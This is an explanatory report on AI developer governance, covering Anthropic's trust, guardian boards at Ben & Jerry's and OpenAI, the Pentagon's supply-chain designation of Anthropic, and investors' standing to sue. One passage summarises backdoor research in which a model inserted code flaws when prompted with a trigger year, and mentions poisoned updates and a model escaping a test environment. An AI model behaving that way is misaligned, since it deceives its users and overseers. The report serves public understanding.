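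The company can also point out that it arranged all this before the public bought any stock. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare are defending a Delaware lawsuit over their attempt to add similar control seven years after their company listed. The idea is not unusual either. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That is a good argument to make to investors, but it isn't evidence about whether founders keep promises to people who own no shares.

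The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that the trust, not the founders, can elect most of its directors. At SpaceX or Meta, one person has enough votes to elect the whole board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders would need the employees' help to take that power from the trustees.

### A trust with little AI expertise

Whether the trust is a serious check also depends on who serves on it. In October 2026 its members were Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined that month. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

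Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The membership supports his view. Anthropic still describes AI safety as one of the fields its trustees should cover, but none of the four has made a career in it, as Christiano had before he left the trust. Parallax listed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as a trustee in the spring, but he was gone by October.

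Electing sensible, independent directors may not take technical knowledge, and Bernanke has experience making decisions that markets dislike. But the trustees now also have powers over Anthropic's Risk Reports, and to use them well they would need to recognize when a company's account of its own tests is too optimistic. Their agreement with Anthropic entitles them to information and resources, which they could use to get help, but the company can refuse requests whose cost it considers clearly unreasonable.

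### Powers that nobody has seen used

In November 2023, as OpenAI's directors were losing their fight with Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. His answer was meant to reassure people with money at stake who feared that a board might suddenly dismiss a successful chief executive. It might be less reassuring to someone who wants the trust to be able to do that in an emergency.

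The public record covers only the trust's use of its power to appoint directors. The trustees may also have influenced decisions privately, and directors who know the trustees can replace them may behave better without any open conflict. In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its safety policy. The board consults the trustees on such changes, but Anthropic has not published their advice. At the time, the trustees' appointees did not make up a majority of the board, although the trustees had been entitled to appoint a majority for 15 months.

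## Whether unelected guardians can hold out against funders

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to funders. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that this could happen, but argue that guardians may also go too far and hurt both the investors and the mission.

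Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that a company can measure profit and pay directors for producing it, but can't measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward anyone for it. Guardians also tend to choose their own successors, so investors cannot replace them. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals", since nobody with money at stake can easily stop them if they misread the mission.

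The two authors know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose purpose conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They say the guardians at the first two caused "double trouble" by harming or endangering investors and bringing about the opposite of what the guardians themselves wanted. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

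### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would hold nine of the 11 seats on the ice-cream company's board. These nine elected their own colleagues and successors, and only they could remove one another. The board guarded the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that damaged the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and through that person controlled the staff.

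For two decades the two sides kept their quarrels private, though the independent directors sometimes considered suing.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the occupied territories. Activists had pressed the board about those sales since around 2014. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law did not let Zinger refuse customers because of where they lived, so he could not stop selling in the settlements and still sell in Israel. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

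The directors did not fully control even their own announcement. The chief executive added a line, against their wishes, saying the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

Unilever bore most of the cost. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including $111 million of shares held by New York's fund. Gioino puts the states' sales at almost $1 billion. Unilever lost nearly $10 billion of its market value in a short period, according to Fried and Reiter, and Gioino gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

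The boycott cannot explain all of that, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. The activist investor Nelson Peltz bought shares, urged the chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, and joined Unilever's board in July 2022. Jope announced his retirement that September. A Reuters headline cited by Fried and Reiter linked his departure to Peltz's arrival and a failed deal with the drug company GSK.

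Unilever overrode the Ben & Jerry's board in June 2022. The directors had tried to end Zinger's licence to sell the ice cream, and he had sued. Unilever settled by making him the permanent owner of the rights to use the brand in Hebrew and Arabic, so he can keep selling it in Israel and the occupied territories.

Court filings later revealed parts of the settlement that ended the directors' 2022 lawsuit. Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups that Mittal would choose, though it could refuse her choices on reasonable grounds. Unilever refused her first two choices, an arbitrator upheld the refusal, and the board sued again in November 2024.

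By then Unilever had decided to separate its ice cream business. The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, listed on the stock market in December 2025 and imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on independent directors, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The others resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. By late January 2026 the only remaining board members were two company appointees, and the former directors were asking a court to let them challenge the changes.

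Fried and Reiter treat this as a case of guardians with too much power, but it can also be read as a case of guardians with too little. The directors could start a fight with Unilever but had no means of winning it, because Unilever could give away the local trademarks and choose the chief executive.

In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, written before the directors left, van den Hoek (2025) took a much more favorable view of the board. She found its formal control "surprisingly resilient" and far better at preserving the mission than contractual promises. Later events count against this finding, but the independent board lasted 25 years, longer than OpenAI and Anthropic have existed combined. She also thought that founders who care about a social purpose should keep control, as Anthropic's founders have since done on most stockholder matters.

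### OpenAI as the second case

Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI's directors repeated the pattern when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, because they endangered the investors' whole stake and still failed to keep him out. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, both had a reputation for caution and later left to found rival companies.

Investors suffered little lasting harm, since OpenAI's value rose almost sixfold in the two years after the board dismissed Altman. The harm to the mission is harder to establish. WilmerHale's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors' motives are uncertain. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway.

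Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring leaves the risk of another crisis in place. Safety questions arise in many AI projects, so the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could block much of the company's business. They don't expect a crisis soon, though. The new directors were presumably chosen because they seemed unlikely to cause one, and rivals could build whatever OpenAI held back. The Foundation also owns part of the company, and its directors like having money to give away. Over decades, Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow, because nobody can predict who will succeed the present directors or what those successors will care about.

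Their reasons for expecting calm are also reasons to expect that guardians will do too little. Roberto Tallarita, another Harvard law professor, whose work they cite, wrote about OpenAI in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much outside cash. In 2024 he added that the state attorneys general who enforce nonprofits' duties are usually too busy and short-staffed to police them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have since done better, pressing OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control, but they were responding to a plan that OpenAI had announced. A guardian's quiet failure to act would be much harder to notice.

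### Anthropic's kill switch

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's because OpenAI's directors must ignore profit on safety questions and Anthropic's trustees never have to. Before the listing, the board majority that the trustees could elect also had limited power. Anthropic's certificate allowed some decisions to require either the approval of 61% of the directors or the consent of the director elected by preferred stockholders. Four of seven directors is 57%, so the trust's appointees could not have met the first condition alone.

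The most important difference, for them, was that a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this power a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. They expect trustees who fear removal to avoid unreasonable decisions. They also doubt that stockholders would use the switch if humanity were really in danger, partly because doing so might lead to public criticism and government intervention.

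That argument assumes that stockholders can tell a real danger from needless caution, but Anthropic's own tests no longer settle that question. If trustees wanted to delay a model because of an ambiguous result, an investor could sincerely think they were overreacting. The switch would discourage trustees from acting on early warnings as well as from acting foolishly. Fried and Reiter concede that it makes guardians more likely to do too little.

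They also noted in May 2026 that the seven founders, who each owned a little under 2% of Anthropic, might refuse to join a vote against the trust. They expected a stock market listing to weaken the founders' ability to block such a vote, but the November listing gave the founders a majority of the general votes.

Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's founders and employees, whom the trust is supposed to check, can now overrule it. If he is right, outside investors have lost the protection that earned Anthropic its better rating.

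Founder control might still be safer than investor control, since the founders plan to give away most of their stock. But NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column, puts each founder's wealth at about $20 billion and warns of groupthink. Former employees told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk to colleagues. The founders also believe that Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful rivals, and all seven could sincerely accept that as a reason to move fast.

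### How much three cases can show

Three companies are a very small sample, and the authors' definition leaves out many others where guardians have had no public crisis. The authors do not claim that guardians always fail. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic if its structure works for 10 or 15 years, but he doubted any would do so sooner.

Ben & Jerry's is also an odd model for an AI developer. Its board supervised one brand inside a much larger company, so the board's decisions could cost Unilever more than the brand was worth. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the guardians' decisions would fall on the business they were appointed to protect, which gives them more reason to consider the consequences. The Ben & Jerry's directors had also gone beyond their remit, according to Fried and Reiter, because the merger documents listed 11 social priorities, such as sustainability and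 opposition to growth hormones in milk, and a boycott was not among them. Delaying a dangerous model would clearly be part of an AI guardian's job, but "the long-term benefit of humanity" is much vaguer than those 11 priorities and easier to stretch.

Guardians may work mostly by deterrence. The Ben & Jerry's board says its objection was enough to make Unilever drop the plan to close the Vermont factory in 2008. Managers who expect an objection may never make the proposal, leaving outsiders nothing to see. The public record therefore probably makes guardians look less effective than they are. However, guardians who did nothing would also leave no public record, and outsiders would need internal documents or testimony to tell the difference.

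Even a guardian who holds out against funders may achieve little. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, the others will rush to take up any profitable work those companies abandon.

### Companies that foundations control

Outside AI, self-appointed controllers have kept control of companies for decades. A charitable trust that supports a school holds roughly 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the shareholder-elected directors at the drug company Novo Nordisk, and foundations control many other successful firms, including the brewer Carlsberg. A 2021 article by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examines how such firms are run.

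Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls to pursue a social purpose directly. Hershey and Novo Nordisk belong to the first type. The trust that controls Hershey needs the company's dividends to fund a school, and the Danish foundation that controls Novo Nordisk uses Novo Nordisk's to pay for medical research, so both usually want what other shareholders want. Their interests can still diverge. A 2008 study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that the trust's control of Hershey cost other investors money.

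These companies are good evidence that a controller with its own votes can keep control for a very long time. They are weak evidence of whether it could give up a large profit for the sake of outsiders, because they seldom have to. The OpenAI Foundation combines the two types, since it is supposed to restrain the company and also depends on the company's shares for money. If it comes to see itself mainly as a charity with a valuable investment, it might last as long as Hershey's trust without ever halting a model.

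### What a guardian needs to survive a conflict

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Boston 25 News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test of a public benefit company comes when the benefit "becomes costly". In November 2026, Frazier (2026) discussed with Tallarita, in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, what would make safety precautions last when they conflict starkly with profit. The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI suggest four requirements.

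Guardians need information early enough to use it. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Anthropic's trustees have a right to ask for documents, but this helps only if they know what to ask for.

A guardian also needs a threat it could carry out without wrecking what it protects. In 2023, the main power of OpenAI's directors was to dismiss the chief executive, and the company nearly lost most of its staff when they used it. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can now halt a single release, a smaller power that it could use repeatedly. Anthropic's trustees can act only through directors, so they might not be able to stop a release in time.

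Employees decided the outcome at OpenAI by siding with Altman. At Ben & Jerry's, the staff answered to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen. A 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, which Fried and Reiter cite, argues that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than the mission. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week. They may still back the trustees in a dispute, but the trustees would have to explain their reasons early and in detail, which OpenAI's directors never did.

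Finally, a guardian needs funding it won't lose by acting. The Ben & Jerry's directors alleged in 2022 that Unilever had refused to pay them, and in 2025 Unilever stopped giving about $5 million a year to the brand's charitable foundation after a dispute over an audit. The OpenAI Foundation is far richer, but most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which could lose value if the foundation stopped a release. Anthropic's trust has no shares to lose, but Fried and Reiter understand that the company pays the trust's expenses. An endowment handed over in advance and invested outside the company would let guardians hire their own lawyers and technical advisers during a dispute.

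## Limits on use when a government presses through partners: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also have leverage over a developer, as investors and suppliers do. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI models and also buys computing from the cloud companies that resell them. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered every company that does business with the military to stop dealing with Anthropic. The order put Anthropic's access to chips and its sales at risk, as well as its Pentagon contract.

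### Whose rules apply on a partner's cloud

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Someone who buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft accepts Anthropic's policy as well as the cloud company's own rules.

Under their late 2025 terms, the three clouds differed in who could watch for violations. Amazon and Google ran Claude on their own systems, and Amazon told customers that it did not store their prompts or share them with model developers. Anthropic advised customers of both clouds to log their own use for at least 30 days, in records that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company could read. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic ran the model itself and handled the data under its own terms, while Microsoft managed access and billing. Anthropic could therefore look for misuse directly on Microsoft's cloud, but on the other two it presumably had to rely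 on its partner to detect and cut off offenders.

Many business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider analyses a prompt and then discards it. In June 2026 Anthropic overrode these agreements for its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered". According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), Anthropic did this because sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request on its own misses the pattern.

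Banks and other regulated firms understood the reason for the rule but could not use the models, because letting Anthropic hold their data would have meant notifying their customers and rewriting contracts. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and bad for business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention to eligible customers. Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

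In September Anthropic announced a compromise, which it began rolling out in November. Logs must still be kept for 30 days, but customers can store them in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the logs for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer gets the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic gets an alert without the data. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the system also works for customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider.

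Customers, not the cloud companies, are on record as pushing for this change. The new system should still work well against stolen passwords, because the customer is then the victim and wants to know, but it is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse.

Anthropic could see even less of what the Pentagon did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partners' platforms. The partners agreed to a special usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have had to learn of a breach of either ban from someone else.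 It also could not alter or shut down a model once it was in place.

### The ultimatum

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

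Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries, if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also made a nearly opposite threat, to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without limits.

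Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million over two years, roughly what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter of 2026.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

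### What the partners did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have barred them from renting chips to Anthropic or reselling Claude if they kept working with the military. Even a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor, according to the judge's March opinion, excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

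In the first week of March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said that the order still allowed customers to use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he hoped the two sides would work it out but that it would not be the end of the world if they didn't. Press reports said that some investors wanted Anthropic to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

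Anthropic also sued in Washington, where its partners were quieter. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no brief from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia. Four technology trade groups filed a joint brief, TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in a personal capacity. However, all four companies invested more in Anthropic later in the year.

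Smaller companies were more nervous. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the order meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government retreated from the order in court without withdrawing it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley, Justice Department lawyers said that defence contractors could use Claude for other work. They also conceded that no statute allowed the wider boycott, but they refused to accept an injunction against it. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could still enforce the boycott by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it.

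### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. It said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the basic rule. The contract language it published tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the company had rushed.

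Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same if the law had changed, while a new Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons could loosen OpenAI's. But OpenAI kept more practical control. By its own account, its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it maintained, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Anthropic had stricter terms but almost no way to check compliance. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the OpenAI arrangement as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, and outsiders have seen too little of the contract to tell whether he was right.

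### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the designation covered | Supplying Pentagon national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Anthropic products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
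| Result | Judge Lin struck it down in California on 27 August 2026 | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, 2-1, on 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Lin suspended the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. In August she ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. Hegseth announced the designation before anyone had written the risk assessment. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, produced a four-page assessment by the next working day. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

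The Washington judges had refused in April to suspend the other designation while the country was fighting a war. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the September ruling upholding it a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse tasks, and that Section 4713 does not require a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it.

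The two courts agreed that Anthropic had meant no harm, and their readings of the two statutes are compatible, but they differed over retaliation. Lin concluded from Michael's continued negotiating that officials did not really fear sabotage. Katsas thought the Pentagon's willingness to keep dealing with an outspoken company showed that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech, had caused the ban.

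On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (petition quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision on the request, and the Section 4713 ban remained in force.

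### The Pentagon's case

A military needs to know that a model it relies on will work in the middle of an operation. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so a buyer has to test for hidden refusals, and test again whenever the supplier sends a new model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

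Anthropic's own research supports this worry. In 2024 its researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Refusals can also be unintentional. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

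Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. If so, a commander would have good reason to object. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses. An early critique on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found serious legal problems with the designation but granted that Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability.

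These are good reasons to buy from someone else but weaker reasons to single out Anthropic, since any developer could hide a behaviour in its next model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box AI. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic lacked the access to do so, government lawyers argued that the company might "poison" an update. But Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

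### How far the limits held

Anthropic kept both limits, though it told the court that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It refused to drop them in the same week that it removed the pause from its safety policy. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. A pause would have let rivals move ahead, while refusing the Pentagon directly lost Anthropic only one customer, so long as the boycott did not spread. Amodei had also defended the two limits publicly for weeks, so everyone would have noticed if he had given way. These differences may explain why Anthropic kept the limits but dropped the pause, though no published document confirms it.

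The limits restrained the Pentagon much less. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already agreed to many military uses, including weapons development. Michael nevertheless told CNBC in November that the company forbade weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks collapsed. As the Pentagon replaces Claude with models from suppliers that accept all lawful uses, Anthropic's bans protect fewer people from surveillance or autonomous weapons.

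Anthropic also needed its partners to resist the boycott. If Amazon and Google had obeyed it literally, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power in the 27 days between Hegseth's announcement and Lin's ruling suspending it. Both companies had reason to resist, because they had billions invested in Anthropic and the order had no legal basis. A lawful order might be harder to refuse. The ban that survived covers only Pentagon work, which the three cloud companies had excluded from the start.

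Even that ban can have wider effects, because it bars contractors from using Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a Pentagon contract. According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether this covers an accounting tool built on Claude, and some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

Under the Washington ruling, a developer that trains a model to refuse tasks gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. Writing the limits only into a contract might not help, since Lin's order describes the two bans on Claude Gov as purely contractual. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military business will have a reason to offer a model with no limits of its own. Google already removed one obstacle to doing so when it dropped its pledge against weapons work in 2025.

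## Who can enforce a promise in law

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because the Pentagon had acted against it. Anyone who wants to enforce a developer's safety promise needs standing, the legal right to bring that claim. Investors, donors and public officials have standing to enforce some promises, but members of the public usually don't, even when a promise is made for their benefit.

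### Stockholders and the public purpose

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its purpose only if they own at least 2% of its shares, alone or together, on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

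Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the stake shareholders need to sue it. The public offering covered about 9% of the company, which implies roughly 12.5 billion shares in all. The 2% threshold is therefore about 250 million shares, worth about $20.8 billion at the offer price of $83. Since Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, shareholders have been able to qualify with $2 million of shares instead. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could bring a case together. After a 38% price rise, like the one on the first day of trading, about 17,500 shares would be enough.

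OpenAI Group is not listed, so its stockholders need the full 2% to sue. Musk's side valued the business at $800 billion, according to the Daily Journal, which would make a 2% stake worth $16 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft could each sue alone, but very few other stockholders could.

The ownership threshold for suing counts shares whether or not they carry votes, so Amazon and Google own enough of Anthropic to qualify. Stockholders' financial interests are among those the directors must balance, so either company could argue that the directors had been too cautious. The trustees could not bring this suit by themselves, because the trust owns only one share.

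A stockholder who qualifies would still probably lose, because Delaware's test for directors is lenient. If a stockholder complained that Anthropic's board had approved a model too early, a court would be unlikely to intervene if the directors had read the Risk Report and questioned the people who wrote it, even if the release went badly. The stockholder would have a better case if the directors had never looked at the test results, or if one of them had a large stake in a customer that was waiting for the model.

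Winning might not bring any money either. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the public benefit rules, a failure to balance counts as neither unless a director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise. The stockholder would therefore mostly be asking for a court order, such as one telling the board to reconsider. In a suit on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so a safety group could not wait for a reckless release, buy $2 million of shares and then sue.

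Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity, but under the Delaware Code its directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the purpose. The rule makes sense because, if everyone could sue, some people would demand a pause while others demanded faster medical research, and judges would end up running the company. But it leaves enforcement to stockholders, who may have bought their shares for the returns. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, but only over the injury and only after it has happened.

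SpaceX's stockholders are in a weaker legal position than Anthropic's. xAI had given up its benefit status before SpaceX acquired it, so a suit over Grok's safety would probably have to be an ordinary claim that directors had damaged the company. SpaceX is also a Texas corporation, and since May 2025 Texas has let listed companies require a minimum stake of up to 3% before stockholders can sue on the company's behalf. At the merger's $1.25 trillion valuation of the combined business, a 3% minimum would be $37.5 billion of stock, almost 19,000 times what a plaintiff needs at Anthropic. Texas also lets companies require stockholders to waive jury trials in disputes about how the company is run.

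### False statements to investors

A safety promise can also lead to a lawsuit if the company misdescribes it while selling shares. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. A buyer must show that the filing was false or misleading on a point that would matter to a reasonable investor. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the document is accurate.

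Suppose a developer wrote in its prospectus that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but it had skipped the tests on one. If the news drove its shares from an offer price of $83 to $60, buyers in the offering could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion on an offering the size of Anthropic's (1.127 billion shares). Nobody has accused Anthropic of anything like this, but with claims that large possible, a company's lawyers might worry more about its prospectus than about California's $1 million penalty.

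The company could reduce that figure by showing that part of the fall had another cause, and buyers whose shares were still worth more than $83 would have no loss to claim. Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court held in 2023 in a case about the software company Slack. Tracing gets much harder once employees and early investors begin selling other shares on the same exchange.

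For later statements, such as an annual report, investors normally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Twitter's shareholders convinced a California jury that Musk had defrauded them by casting doubt on his agreement to buy the company, but in November 2026 he asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict (Berg 2026, *Musk Asks 9th Circ. To Toss Twitter Shareholder Fraud Verdict*).

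Courts usually dismiss claims over general statements such as "committed to safety", because they assume no sensible investor relies on them. Specific statements carry more legal risk for a company. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia in 2010, stockholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record. The judge let the case proceed, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million.

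A company can protect itself by warning investors about what might go wrong. Anthropic has told investors that its governance may lead to decisions that hurt them financially, so a stockholder who lost money when the company delayed a model would struggle to argue that they hadn't been warned. Similarly, a developer that warned it might loosen its safety policy would be hard to sue for doing so.

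A risk warning does not protect a company from investor lawsuits if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had described data leaks as a future possibility after discovering that a bug had exposed data from users of its social network, Google+. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer might face a similar lawsuit if it warned investors that its models "could" escape a test environment when one already had.

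Investors can recover only what they lost on their shares. If a safety lapse stays secret, or becomes public without lowering the share price, they have no loss to sue over, however much it endangered other people.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors to a charity normally can't sue over what it does with their money, because that is the attorney general's job. Musk tried to get around this by arguing that the $38 million he gave OpenAI in its early years had created a charitable trust, so OpenAI had to use the money for the purpose he intended. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves at the charity's expense and Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI's commercial arm had taken over the charity and sold its most valuable assets.

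OpenAI answered that the donations came without conditions. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations were too vague to create a trust. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, they also argued that Musk was suing to slow down a competitor of xAI, which he denied.

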